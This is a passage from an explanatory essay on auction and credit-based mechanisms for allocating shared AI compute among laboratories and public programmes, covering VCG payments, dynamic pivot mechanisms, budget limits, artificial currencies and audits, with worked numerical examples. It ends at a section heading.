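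In the earlier two-block example, A valued a first block at $10 million and a second at $6 million, B at $7 million and $3 million, and C at $4 million and $1 million. Suppose the power for one block, at the shadow price, costs $2 million if A uses it and $1 million if B or C does. The adjusted values are then $8 million and $4 million for A, $6 million and $2 million for B, and $3 million and zero for C, so A and B still get one block each. A pays $2 million for power and $3 million for displacing C. B pays $1 million for power and $4 million for displacing A's second block. Each pays $5 million in total, whereas without the charge for power A paid $4 million and B paid $6 million.

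Under VCG payments, A's reports do not affect what A pays for a given number of blocks. A simpler rule, charging both winners the highest losing adjusted report plus the cost of their power, lacks this property. That losing report is A's own 4, for its second block, so A could cut this part of its payment from 4 to 3 by claiming that a second block was worthless to it.

The random offers are less satisfactory here. The planner picks a developer, one of the figures it reported and a price. It sells the developer a single block if that figure is at least the price, and leaves all the other blocks idle. As stated, this rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose the planner picks A's figure for a second block and a price of $8 million. A gets nothing if it honestly reports $6 million. If it reports $8 million instead, it pays $8 million for one block, which is its first and so worth $10 million. The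 planner could probably repair the rule by giving A a first block free and offering only the second at the random price.

The regret bound depends on T as before, but it grows quickly with the number of blocks. With d constrained resources, the fixed-point method's bound is of order (K² + d)√T for one block and (K²N² + dN)√T for N blocks, up to logarithmic factors. With three developers (K = 3), going from one block to ten raises the first term in parentheses from 9 to 900. If no developer wants more than one block, that term stays at 9.

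### Tests with simulated developers

We can learn little from the theorems about realistic horizons, so the simulations matter more. Dai and colleagues represent each developer with a small neural network and train it by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The network receives the developer's value, the date and the current shadow price, and its estimates determine the report. With γ at 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen rounds away hardly count. The networks play a 1,000-round game 1,000 times, choosing reports at random at first and relying increasingly on what they have learned.

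In the basic setting, online packing, five developers compete for one block per round. Each award draws on five constrained resources, and values and consumptions are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The other four settings each change part of this. Under random availability, each developer has its own resource and can use the block in only 55% of rounds. Under the fairness constraint, one developer draws on one resource and the other four share a second. In the third, more valuable requests tend to consume more, which violates the assumption that value and consumption are independent. The last allows up to three blocks per round.

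The comparison methods are the dual mirror descent of Balseiro and colleagues and a similar algorithm called Simple, both of which assume honest reports. The table shows the better of their two results on each measure. Welfare is the total value of the awards as a percentage of the best total attainable in hindsight. The rank correlation is 1 if higher values always come with higher reports and 0 if the two are unrelated.

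| Setting | Welfare, best non-strategic method | Welfare, IAPD with FTRL | Welfare, IAPD with fixed points | Rank correlation, best non-strategic method | Rank correlation, IAPD with FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online packing | 67.8% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Random availability | 59.0% | 85.5% | 89.5% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Fairness constraint | 82.0% | 89.3% | 85.6% | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Correlated value and consumption | 53.0% | 81.3% | 85.0% | −0.09 | 0.69 |
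| Several blocks | 69.8% | 88.9% | not reported | 0.40 | 0.70 |

IAPD with FTRL does much better than the other methods in every setting, including the one that violates its independence assumption. Under the other methods, reports in online packing carry almost no information about need, much as they did when the planner gave away a single block to whoever made the highest claim.

Neither of the other methods charges developers anything, so much of IAPD's advantage may come simply from charging for compute instead of giving it away. Even under IAPD, the learners are still some way from honest. In online packing, the developer with the highest true adjusted value won in 68% of rounds, compared with 43% for the better of the other methods. With several blocks, the planner chose the right allocation 48% of the time, compared with 12%. Some of the remaining errors may come from exploration,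 which should account for about one round in ten.

The fixed-point method improved welfare by two to four percentage points in three settings and reduced it by nearly four under the fairness constraint. With that constraint, the search often failed to find a good fixed point because a small change in price switched many past awards at once, as with A and B. The extra computation took at most about 0.17 seconds per update, which could matter to a cloud provider that assigns jobs continuously but would not matter to a planner who revises prices every few months.

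### How much the payments do alone

Dai and colleagues also ran an ablation under the fairness constraint, removing parts of IAPD to see what each contributes. Payments alone, with the shadow price changing every round and no exploration, gave welfare of 92.6%. Freezing the price within epochs reduced this to 90.7%, and adding random offers for exploration reduced it further to 89.3%. The better method without payments reached 82.0%, so all of IAPD's advantage in this setting comes from payments, and the other two parts reduce it.

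In return, the planner gets better information. The rank correlation between values and reports rose from 0.304 with payments alone to 0.320 when prices were also frozen, and to 0.341 when random offers were added. The share of rounds in which the right developer won rose from 45.9% to 53.5%, almost entirely because of the frozen price.

A planner choosing on this result alone should use the payments and leave out the slower price changes and random offers. Those two parts would give up three points of welfare for a modest gain in honesty, and a planner wants honest reports chiefly because they lead to better awards. The case for including them is therefore weaker than Dai and colleagues suggest. They expected the welfare loss, since both parts sacrifice value by design, but they regard the two as pivotal for restraining strategic behaviour.

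Other conditions might favour the full mechanism. All values here lie between 0.5 and 1, so giving the block to the wrong developer loses relatively little value. More patient developers would have more to gain from manipulating a price that changes every round, although small random penalties would deter them less. The fixed-point method also needs a reliable record of past values. For a different model, in which the planner cannot use money, *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) finds that ignoring strategic reporting can do substantially more harm than enforcing truthfulness. An ablation with scarcer resources and more patient learners would show whether this also holds for IAPD.

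### From learning programs to organisations

Simulated learners are useful for finding faults in a mechanism. The experimenters did not program them to exaggerate, so when they learn to do so under dual mirror descent, the rules must be rewarding it. When they fail to exploit a mechanism, that is weaker evidence that the mechanism is truthful, because a different learner might succeed.

Research on ordinary auctions shows how much the bidders' learning algorithm matters. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each with Q-learning bidders. Bids settled where theory predicts in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, they drifted down to an average of 0.24, which resembles tacit collusion. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) describes a result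 for two bidders using another family of algorithms, in which the bidder with the lower value ends up bidding strictly below that value even in a second-price auction. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the main commercial bidding systems work very differently from Q-learning. They spread a fixed budget over many auctions, often with a shadow price of their own.

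The simulated developers had a million rounds of practice, while an AI laboratory would go through a five-year programme once. But a laboratory could read the rules beforehand, hire economists to look for weaknesses and talk to its rivals. Unlike a laboratory, the simulated developers also could not misstate their consumption and had no stake in what anyone else received.

People may also not see that honesty is in their interest. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020) notes that experiments and field evidence cast doubt on whether participants understand the incentives in truthful mechanisms, even those where honesty is best whatever others do. IAPD is harder to understand than those, so some laboratories would probably exaggerate anyway. Their managers would have to accept that honesty benefits them in most rounds if they discount the future enough and their rivals are mostly honest too. They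 would also have to accept that the penalty for a million-dollar exaggeration might be less than $2,000.

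## Payments when needs change over time and cash is limited

IAPD models each round's value as a fresh draw, unrelated to what a developer received before. But in training, a laboratory halfway through a run usually needs next month's compute more than it needed this month's, because a half-trained model is worth little.

Suppose a planner awards one block this month and another next month, with all values in millions of dollars. B values each block at 6. A values this month's block at 5. If A gets that block, it will value next month's at 8. Otherwise, it will value next month's at 5. A planner that looks only at current values gives B both blocks, for a total of 12. Giving both to A yields 13, and splitting them yields 11 in either order.

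Monthly second-price auctions would not reliably find the better plan, even if both developers looked ahead. If A wins the first block, it gets 5 now and gains 2 next month, when it would pay 6 for a block worth 8. If B wins the first block, it gets 6 now and gains 1 next month, when it would pay 5 for a block worth 6. The first block is therefore worth 7 to each developer, so their bids tie and chance decides who wins.

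### Charging for later losses too

Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the VCG payment to problems of this kind. In every round, each developer reports its whole outlook, including how its later needs depend on what it receives now. The planner picks the plan with the greatest total value and charges each developer

payment = L₀ + δL₁.

Here L₀ is what the others lose in this round because the developer is present. L₁ is what this round's allocation costs them later, assuming that the planner does the best it can for them from the next round on. Like γ in IAPD, δ is the discount factor. The example ignores discounting, so δ is 1. (A's plan is the better one whenever δ is above one half.)

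A pays 6 each month because B loses a block worth 6 and this month's award does not affect what B could gain next month. A therefore loses 1 in the first month and gains 2 in the second. Its total gain of 1 equals the amount its presence adds to total value, which is 13 with A and 12 without it.

If B exaggerated by reporting 7 for each block, it would win both. The planner would charge it 8 for the first block (5 for the block A loses now and 3 for the drop in A's value next month) and 5 for the second, so B would pay 13 for blocks worth 12. A developer whose need will stay at 5 cannot gain by posing as A either, since it would pay 6 for the first block and have no valuable second block to make up for it.

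The charge can be much smaller than in a one-off auction. In the single-block example, developers A, B and C valued a block at $10 million, $7 million and $4 million. Suppose each needs only one block, a new block arrives every month, and each month's delay reduces a block's value by 10%. A gets the first block, so B and C each wait a month longer than they would have without A. This reduces their combined value from $10.6 million to $9.54 million, and A pays the difference of $1.06 million, compared with $7 million when there was only one block.

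It can also be larger. Bergemann and Välimäki consider bidders who discover what a resource is worth to them only by using it. Suppose A is sure that a block is worth 9.5 to it every month, and C is sure of 5. B would need to use the block for a month to learn whether it is worth 0 or 10 a month, which are equally likely. With δ at 0.9 and no end date, A should always get the block. Without A, the planner would give B the block for a month, then give it to whichever of B and C valued it more. That plan is worth the equivalent of 7.25 a month, so A pays 7.25 a month, although neither rival currently expects the block to be worth more than 5.

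Under this mechanism, reporting truthfully is each developer's best response whatever the others' current needs are, provided the others also report truthfully. This guarantee is stronger than IAPD's near-truthful equilibrium but weaker than a dominant strategy. Every developer is willing to keep participating, whatever has happened so far. The planner also has to commit to less than under IAPD. It must honor this month's charges, but it never has to keep a bad price until an epoch ends, because its optimal plan stays optimal as time passes.

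In exchange, the planner needs far more knowledge. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that only each developer's present state is private, and that everyone knows the probabilities with which its needs will change, given that state and what it is allotted. IAPD's planner needs to know none of this. For frontier training, the probabilities are the hard part, because a planner would need an agreed forecast of how much another month of compute raises the value of the next, which laboratories themselves often can't predict.

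### Keeping the money among the developers

In the two-month example, A and B create 13 of value and pay out 12 of it. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs payments that developers make to one another, so no money leaves the group. The paper's balanced team mechanism charges or rewards a developer for how its report changes the payoffs the others can expect.

Suppose everyone knows B's values, and the planner thinks A's need is equally likely to grow to 8 or stay at 5. B's expected value is zero if A reports growth and 12 if A reports no growth, so it is 6 before A reports. If A reports growth, B's expected value falls by 6, and A pays B 6. If A reports no growth, B's expected value rises by 6, and B pays A 6.

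| A's true need | A's gain if it reports growth | A's gain if it reports no growth |
|---|---|---|
| Will grow | 13 − 6 = 7 | 6 |
| Will not grow | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 |

A does best by being honest in both cases, and B ends up with 6 either way. Together they keep the full 13 or 12, compared with 1 or 2 under the dynamic pivot mechanism.

The assumptions are again strong. In the version with balanced payments, the planner must know the odds that needs will change, and one developer's news must carry no information about another's. If A's need grows four times out of five, B receives an average of 3.6 from the payments above that the planner never intended. Honesty is a developer's best reply only on average, and only if its rivals are honest and its beliefs about them are correct. Developers may also prefer to walk out when a large payment falls due. According to Bergemann and Välimäki, Athey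 and Segal can rule this out when participants are patient and their circumstances keep changing so that everyone eventually gets a turn. Officials running a public programme would also find it awkward to explain why they had paid a rich laboratory for not needing compute.

### When the winner cannot pay

Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, A pays 6 in a month when the block is worth only 5 to it, so it has to finance the difference. Charging A 4 now and 8 next month would keep the total the same, but a developer that values the first block at 5 and later blocks at nothing could then pose as A, take the block for 4 and leave, even though B valued it at 6. Bergemann and Välimäki use this kind of argument to show that, if preferences can vary widely enough, no other payment schedule keeps their guarantees without charging or paying developers who no longer affect the allocation.

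If the planner capped each charge at what the winner said it could afford, every winner would understate its cash. A developer that owed $7 million under the VCG rule could claim to have only $1 million and pay that. A rival with little need for compute could win by reporting an enormous value, then also claim to have only $1 million.

*Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) describes a sound alternative for a single block. The planner takes the lesser of each developer's value and its cash limit, awards the block to the developer with the highest figure and charges the second-highest figure. In the earlier case where A valued the block at 10 but could raise only 5, B still wins. But the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A can't buy the block from B, because A can offer at most 5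 and the block is worth 7 to B.

With two or more identical blocks, Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no such auction exists if cash limits are private. In their model, developers may want several blocks, value each one equally, and cannot pay a cent above their limit. No deterministic auction can then meet all of these conditions at once:

- Honest reporting of both value and cash is a dominant strategy, and nobody pays more than its blocks are worth to it.
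- The planner does not pay out money on balance.
- The outcome is always Pareto optimal.

Suitable auctions exist if each developer wants only one block. A planner that is allowed to pay the losers can also get around the limits.

If the planner knows everyone's cash limit, a clinching auction satisfies all three conditions. The price of a block rises gradually from zero. At each price, a developer demands as many blocks as its remaining cash can buy, as long as the price is below what a block is worth to it. Whenever the other developers' total demand drops below the number of blocks left, the developer "clinches" the difference, buying those blocks at the current price.

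Suppose a public programme values each of two blocks at 10 and has 6 to spend, while a laboratory values each at 9 and has 8. When the price per block passes 3, the programme can no longer afford both, so the laboratory clinches one for 3 and has 5 left. When the price passes 5, the laboratory drops out and the programme gets the other block for 5.

If cash limits are private, the programme can do better by claiming to have 7. The laboratory then has to wait until the price reaches 3.5 to clinch its block, which leaves it with 4.5, and the programme pays 4.5 instead of 5. The lie works by making the laboratory use up more of its cash. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that for two bidders the clinching auction is essentially the only one that meets the conditions, even when limits are public, so a planner can't avoid the problem by choosing a different design.

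A Pareto optimal allocation can also fall short of the highest possible total value. If the laboratory has a budget of 10 instead of 8, it can outlast the programme and take both blocks, paying 3 for one and 6 for the other. The total value is then 18, but it would have been 20 if the programme, which values the blocks more, had received both. No trade would make both better off, because the programme can offer at most 6 for a block worth 9 to the laboratory.

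### Can the planner find out who has what?

A public programme's budget is often on public record, but a laboratory's limit is whatever its investors will supply, which can change within weeks and may depend on whether the laboratory wins the compute. Dobzinski and colleagues call the nature of budget limits "somewhat of a mystery", because these limits often do not reflect what the bidder could really pay.

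*Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (Bhattacharya, Conitzer and colleagues, 2009) partly solves the problem of developers misreporting their cash. It shows that if the resource is infinitely divisible, no developer gains in a clinching auction by understating its cash. The planner then only has to prevent overstatement, which it can do by asking for proof of funds, such as a bank statement, or by randomising the payment. For example, a developer that claims to have 10 and owes 5 would pay either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, so it risks a bill it cannot pay if it has overstated its cash.

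Chip-hours for small jobs are close to divisible, but large clusters are not. With indivisible units, Bhattacharya and colleagues find a case in which a bidder with a budget of 4 gains by reporting a budget of 3. They fix this by running the auction as if the resource were divisible, then using the resulting shares as odds in a lottery for the whole stock. Bidders then do best on average by reporting truthfully. In a compute pool, however, this lottery would give one developer every block in the round and the others none.

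Other realistic features of compute make the impossibility return even when every cash limit is public. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) proves it for just two identical items when each bidder privately values a second item less than the first. IAPD assumes this same pattern when there are several blocks. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) proves it for bidders who want different items and keep private which items they want. Laboratories whose software suits different chips could be such bidders.

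It's unclear how much large firms would use these opportunities to bid strategically. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) models bidders in Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz radio spectrum as simply demanding, in each round, the package that suits them best at current prices. The model predicted the outcomes well, which is mildly encouraging for a planner, although a model can predict who wins what and still be wrong about some bidders' motives.

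### Making a fixed sum last

A developer with a fixed sum for a whole programme must decide how much to bid each month. Online advertisers face this problem thousands of times a day, and most leave it to software that scales their bids down. *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (Balseiro and Gur, 2019) analyses this practice, known as pacing.

The method is much like the planner's shadow price, except that each bidder applies it to its own money. A bidder with value v bids v/(1 + μ), or all its remaining cash if that is less. It raises μ after spending more than its target for the round and lowers μ after spending less. Suppose its value is always 6, its target is 1 per round, μ starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The bidder first bids 3. If it wins and pays 2.5, μ rises to 1.15 and its next bid is 2.79. If it loses, μ falls to 0.9 and its next bid is 3.16.

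Balseiro and Gur show that when all bidders pace their spending, none can gain much by switching to another strategy if there are many auctions and many competitors, but a compute pool would have few auctions and few competitors.

*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for the bidders as a group. It measures liquid welfare, which is the sum of the total value each bidder receives, capped at the bidder's starting cash. If everyone paces, liquid welfare is at least half of the best attainable, minus a term that grows roughly like √T, where T is the number of auctions. This holds even if the bids never settle. With three developers, 60 monthly auctions and values of at most 1, that term is about 53 if we ignore constants, while half of the best attainable total is at most 30, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a programme of that size. It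 also assumes independent rounds, as IAPD does.

Liquid welfare is an odd goal for a public planner. In the last clinching example, where the laboratory had 10 to spend, giving both blocks to the programme produces the most total value. But that allocation has the lowest liquid welfare, only 6, because the programme's value is counted only up to the cash it has.

Pacing also obscures the values that a truthful mechanism is supposed to collect. A programme that values a block at 10 and has a μ of 1.5 bids 10/(1 + 1.5) = 4. A laboratory that values it at 6 and has a μ of 0.2 bids 6/(1 + 0.2) = 5 and wins. The planner sees only the bids, so it cannot tell whether the programme bid less because it needed the block less or because it was short of money.

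### A rich laboratory and a public programme

Payments sort developers largely by access to capital when some can borrow against future revenue and others depend on an annual appropriation. One defence of letting cash decide is that investors fund laboratories whose plans they believe in, so wealth carries some information about need. But investors look for profit, and a programme that studies safety or disease may produce large benefits that nobody can charge for.

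The most direct remedy is to give the programme more money. If the same government funds the programme and owns the pool, the payments come back to it. (Money that the programme can spend only on compute is in effect a currency of credits, which needs rules of its own.)

A planner can also grant a bidding credit, which is a discount on the price for certain bidders. Suppose the programme values a single block at 10 but has only 6 to spend, and the laboratory values it at 9 and has ample cash. In a second-price auction, the laboratory wins. With a 40% discount, the programme can bid up to 10, because it would pay only 6 at that price. It wins at a price of 9 and pays 5.4. But the discount also helps bidders who value the block less. A programme with the same cash that valued the block at only 6 would make the same bid and win, which would waste 3 of value.

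A set-aside reserves part of the supply for eligible bidders. When Canada auctioned 105 MHz of mobile phone spectrum in 2008, it reserved 40 MHz for new entrants, hoping that more competition would lower prices. The auction raised C$4.25 billion. Hyndman and Parmeter (2011), in *Efficiency or Competition?*, estimate that it would have raised about 10% more without the set-aside.

However, Christian Dippon, an economist at the consultancy NERA, calculated that revenue exceeded the average predicted value by 138%, and blamed this mainly on the arbitrage opportunities that the set-aside created. He wrote for TELUS, one of the three large carriers that could not bid for the reserved spectrum, so his account should be read with some caution. Both findings can be true, because he compares revenue with predictions, while Hyndman and Parmeter compare it with what the same auction would raise under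 different rules.

The entrants' fate matters more than the revenue. The 2008 set-aside helped new firms win spectrum, but many of them eventually sold their licences to the established carriers, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. Those that did launch services concentrated on a handful of larger markets. Canada's next big auction, of 700 MHz spectrum, again produced no nationwide challenger, though one entrant won valuable spectrum in every market. This is one country's experience, and entrants also needed networks and customers, which cheap spectrum could not provide.

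Bidding credits have also been abused. In an American spectrum auction that ended in 2015, two companies backed by the satellite broadcaster Dish Network claimed about $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The Federal Communications Commission denied the discounts because it found that Dish effectively controlled both companies.

Compute is harder to hoard than spectrum. A spectrum licence lasts for years and can gain value while its owner does nothing, but unused time on a cluster can't be saved for later. A planner that owns the hardware can also forbid resale, but a rich laboratory could still pay an eligible startup to train a model for it, so the planner would have to check whose work runs on the reserved chips.

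## Allocation with credits instead of money

Public programmes often cannot charge for compute, or prefer not to because prices favour developers with cash. But when a block of compute is free, as in the first example, every developer that wants it reports the highest value it can. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* that such reports reveal at most whether a developer wants the resource at all.

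When the planner allocates compute repeatedly, it can make developers give up future compute in exchange for compute now. Suppose that B values this month's block at 6 and A values it at either 10 or 4, which only A knows. If asking for the block doesn't affect later rounds, A always asks. If winning reduces the value A can expect from later rounds by 6, A asks only when the block is worth 10. This reduction is the VCG payment, taken in later compute instead of money. It works best on patient developers, who care most about later rounds, whereas the proofs for IAPD require developers to be impatient.

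Repetition alone is not enough. According to Dai and colleagues, repeated mechanisms without money usually assume that the planner knows how each developer's values are distributed, has fixed everyone's share in advance, or can verify reports.

### An auction paid in credits

The simplest way to make developers trade future compute for current compute is to give them credits, an artificial currency they can spend only inside the scheme. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method.

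1. The planner gives each developer a budget of credits at the start.
2. In every round, it runs an ordinary payment mechanism, such as a second-price auction, and collects the payments in credits.
3. Once a developer's balance falls below the largest charge it could face, the planner treats all its later reports as zero.

If every award uses at least one credit, the planner cannot award more blocks than it has issued credits, so the supply of credits also enforces a long-term constraint.

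Setting the budgets is difficult. Suppose a developer would pay an average of $3 million a month in an auction for money, and one credit stands for $1 million. It would then need about 180 credits over 60 months. With that budget, it can report its true value every month and expect its credits to last. With 90 credits, it has to scale down its bids, much as cash-limited bidders do. With 360, it can exaggerate its value, because it would otherwise have credits left over at the end.

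Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, in *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (2021), show how to convert any one-round payment mechanism into a repeated one that uses credits. Both the gain from lying and the loss of efficiency shrink toward zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Blanchard and Jaillet report that the possible gain from lying is of order √(log T / T) per round. For values between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 per round over 10,000 rounds but 0.26 over 60.

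To set the right budgets, the planner needs to know how each developer's values are distributed. An earlier version of the work shows that samples from those distributions are enough. But a planner would probably take its samples from past requests, and Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, warn that such records are unreliable if the earlier rules rewarded exaggeration. Any programme that has been giving compute away based on written applications probably has this problem.

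### Keeping a balance of promises

Instead of using money, the planner can also track how much value it owes each developer. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, use this "promised utility" as a running balance. In each round, the planner multiplies each developer's reported value by a weight that depends on the balances, and gives the block to the developer with the highest result. The winner's balance then falls and the others' rise, which lowers the winner's weight and its chance of getting the next block.

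Suppose A has won several blocks recently, so its weight is now 0.9, while B's is 1. If A values the next block at 8 and B values it at 7.5, A's weighted report is 7.2, so B wins. A loses this block because of its earlier wins, and giving it to B lowers the total value by only 0.5.

The planner calculates the changes in the balances so that honest reporting is exactly a best reply in every round if the others are honest too, whereas with credits it is only approximately best. For two developers with discount factor β, Balseiro and colleagues prove that the average loss of value under promised utility shrinks in proportion to 1 − β, and that no mechanism without money can converge faster. With fixed budgets, the loss shrinks no faster than √(1 − β). Ignoring constants, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 under promised utility, but only from 0.32 to 0.1 with fixed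 budgets.

A planner can promise a developer only as much future compute as it will have, whereas it can always owe more money. It also cannot punish a developer that already expects almost nothing from later rounds. In the mechanism of Balseiro and colleagues, when a developer's balance gets too close to zero, the planner switches to a lottery with fixed odds that ignores developers' reports.

Blanchard and Jaillet extend the approach to any number of developers and a much wider range of value distributions. Over T rounds, the average loss per round ranges from order 1/T to order 1/√T. Losses are smallest when developers' values are often close, because the planner can then reward or punish a developer with little loss of value, as in the example where B won. They are larger when values take only a few levels and seldom tie. Over 60 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total loss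 is about 1 in the best case and 8 in the worst.

The planner again has to know every developer's value distribution, and needs must be independent from round to round. When a laboratory has a half-trained model, its past awards affect its present needs, and Blanchard and Jaillet leave such cases for future work.

### Half of an ideal share

A planner that doesn't know how much developers value compute can still fix each developer's share and guarantee it a minimum utility. In *The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market*, Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer (2019) study first-price auctions in which developers bid credits. A developer's ideal utility is what it would get if it had no competitors but could take no more than its fair share. For a developer with a one-third share of a 60-month programme, that is in effect the utility of its best 20 months. They prove that each developer can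 secure about half of its ideal utility however its rivals bid, even if they bid only to obstruct it.

Taking turns can be much worse. Suppose each of ten developers needs the block in one month out of ten, at random. Its turn also comes one month in ten, so it gets the block when it needs it only once in a hundred months on average, which gives it a tenth of its ideal utility.

Training runs usually need compute for many consecutive months. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, study requests that are worthless unless the developer can keep the resource for the full period. Their examples are scientific instruments such as telescopes. In a plain auction, a developer can book a long block at a low price in a quiet month and shut out more valuable requests later. They therefore set a reserve price of two credits per round for any booking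 longer than one round, while the planner issues only one credit per round in total.

In a 60-month programme with three equal developers, each would get 20 credits. If developer A always bids 2 a month, its credits cover 10 months, half of its fair share. Rivals have to spend at least 2 a month to keep A out, so their 40 credits can block it for at most 20 months. A higher reserve would reduce the number of months A's credits cover, while a lower one would let rivals block it for longer. Banerjee and colleagues prove that no mechanism without money can guarantee every developer more than half of its ideal utility when requests last many rounds.

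Their guarantee also subtracts a term of order √T, again about 8 over 60 rounds if we ignore constants. If a month of use is worth at most 1, half of A's ideal utility is at most 10, so this guarantee is also weak for a short programme. They also assume that a request disappears if the planner cannot serve it at once. That may be true for an astronomer watching a brief event, but a laboratory that cannot start training in March will usually still want to start in April.

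### Catching a liar by comparison

*Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) also fixes each developer's share, but relies on the identical value distributions mentioned earlier. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each entitled to half of the blocks, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both are honest and the higher report wins, each gets an average value of 1/3 per round. But if B is honest and A reports 1 whenever its value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, A wins every block it values above 0.5. A's average rises to 3/8, B's falls to 1/4, and the total falls from 2/3 to 5/8.

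The planner can detect this lie because half of A's reports are 0 and half are 1, while B's are spread evenly. For each developer, the planner calculates the share of reports at or below each level and compares it with the same share for everyone else's reports. If the largest gap exceeds a threshold, which falls as evidence accumulates, the planner stops the whole allocation. Yin and colleagues prove that the total gain from lying over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of developers.

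The published threshold is far too cautious for a compute programme. With a 5% allowance for error, it stays above the largest possible gap for about 20,000 rounds. Until then, the planner would not catch even a developer that claimed the maximum every time. A stricter test would catch liars sooner but would need a new proof. The planner would still mistake honest differences between, say, a public safety institute and a commercial laboratory for lies, and could not detect exaggeration by comparing developers if they all exaggerated in the same way.

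### Audits in place of prior knowledge

When developers differ and the planner doesn't know their value distributions, it can check some reports. In the simplest mechanism of Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, the developer with the highest report wins the block, and the planner then audits the winner with probability p. The audit reveals the block's true value to the winner. If the report was false, the planner permanently excludes that developer.

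If values are between 0 and 1, a developer that lies gains at most 1 in the current round but loses all its future awards with probability p. When p is 0.5, a developer that expects future awards worth more than 2 has no reason to lie.

With K developers, regret is at most K(K − 1)/p in any equilibrium, whatever the value distributions. For example, with three developers, 60 monthly awards and an audit probability p of 0.5, the planner would run about 30 audits and regret would be at most 12, or 0.2 per round. If the planner audited every award, regret would be at most 6. Unlike most of the bounds described so far, this one is useful for a programme this short.

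A fixed audit probability p wastes audits on developers that already have a lot to lose, and near the end it is too low to deter anyone. A refined version, AdaAudit, audits more often both as the end approaches and when the winner is a developer that seldom wins. It has an equilibrium in which total regret is at most K², or 9 with three developers, however long the programme lasts. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of T. AdaAudit has to estimate how often each developer would win if everyone were honest, so it lets developers flag a biased estimate. Dai and colleagues prove that developers benefit from doing so.

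The refinement does not reduce auditing in a short programme. If three developers win equally often and one of them always values the block at 0.5 or more, AdaAudit's formula requires the planner to audit every award once fewer than about 240 rounds remain.

The audits would be hard to carry out. A planner can check how many chip-hours a laboratory used, but the value of a training run may be unclear for years, even to the laboratory. Dai and colleagues extend their results to audits that are noisy or that developers can distort, within limits. The penalty is also so severe that a government might be unwilling to impose it, since doing so could permanently exclude one of only three laboratories. If the laboratories suspect this, the threat will not keep them honest.

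### Karma and chip-hours

Several governments might also pool chips they already own, and would then expect to get back what they lend. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) gives an example in which three participants, A, B and C, each contribute one block a month. A and B want two blocks each in all three months of the example, while C wants none in the first two months and six in the third.

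If the planner divides each month's blocks as evenly as demand allows, A and B get 1.5 each in the first two months, and everyone gets one in the third. A and B end up with four blocks each and C with one, although each wanted six in total. If the planner instead repaid C in the third month for the two blocks it had lent, C would receive all of that month's blocks, and each participant would end up with three.

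Karma, which Vuppalapati and colleagues presented in 2023, allocates compute using credits. It guarantees each participant a fraction of its own share and offers the remaining compute first to those who have received the least so far. Participants earn credits when others borrow their unused compute and spend credits when they borrow. One credit always covers the same amount of compute.

When allocation depends on past use, participants have a new reason to lie, because what they request now affects their priority later. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no mechanism can do all four of the following: treat participants the same regardless of identity, give lenders this kind of priority, leave no wanted compute idle, and ensure that no participant ever gains by lying. Karma lets participants gain by lying and does not meet their definition of fair repayment.

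*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's internal market for compute and proves two theorems against Karma and similar schemes. It calls these schemes chip-hour mechanisms because each participant has a right to a certain amount of compute and some choice about when to use it.

The first theorem is that, with n developers, no chip-hour mechanism can guarantee anyone more than 1/n of a fair total. Suppose three developers share three blocks a month for three months, so a fair total is three blocks each. A wants all three blocks in the first month and nothing afterwards, while B and C want all three every month. The planner sees three identical requests in the first month from developers with identical rights, so it gives each of them one block. A ends up with only that block, a third of its fair total.

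The second theorem shows that chip-hour mechanisms can waste value when some requests matter more than others. Suppose two blocks are available in each of two rounds, and two teams each want both blocks every round. Team 1 values a block at 1 in the first round and at a small ε in the second. Team 2 values a block at ε in the first round and 1 in the second. Their requests are identical in chip-hours, so a chip-hour scheme splits the blocks equally and each team gets a value of 1 + ε. If team 1 instead took both blocks in the first round and team 2 took both in the second, each would get 2.

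A team that tries to express these differences by asking for less when its need is low can leave useful blocks idle. Suppose that only team 1 wants the two first-round blocks, at 0.4 each, and that both teams value second-round blocks at 1. Under Karma, if team 1 takes the first-round blocks, it loses priority and gets nothing in the second round, for a total of 0.8. It does better by asking for nothing at first and sharing the second-round blocks, for a total of 1. The first-round blocks then go unused, although team 1 could have gained an extra 0.8 from them without taking anything from team 2.

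### Prices that move

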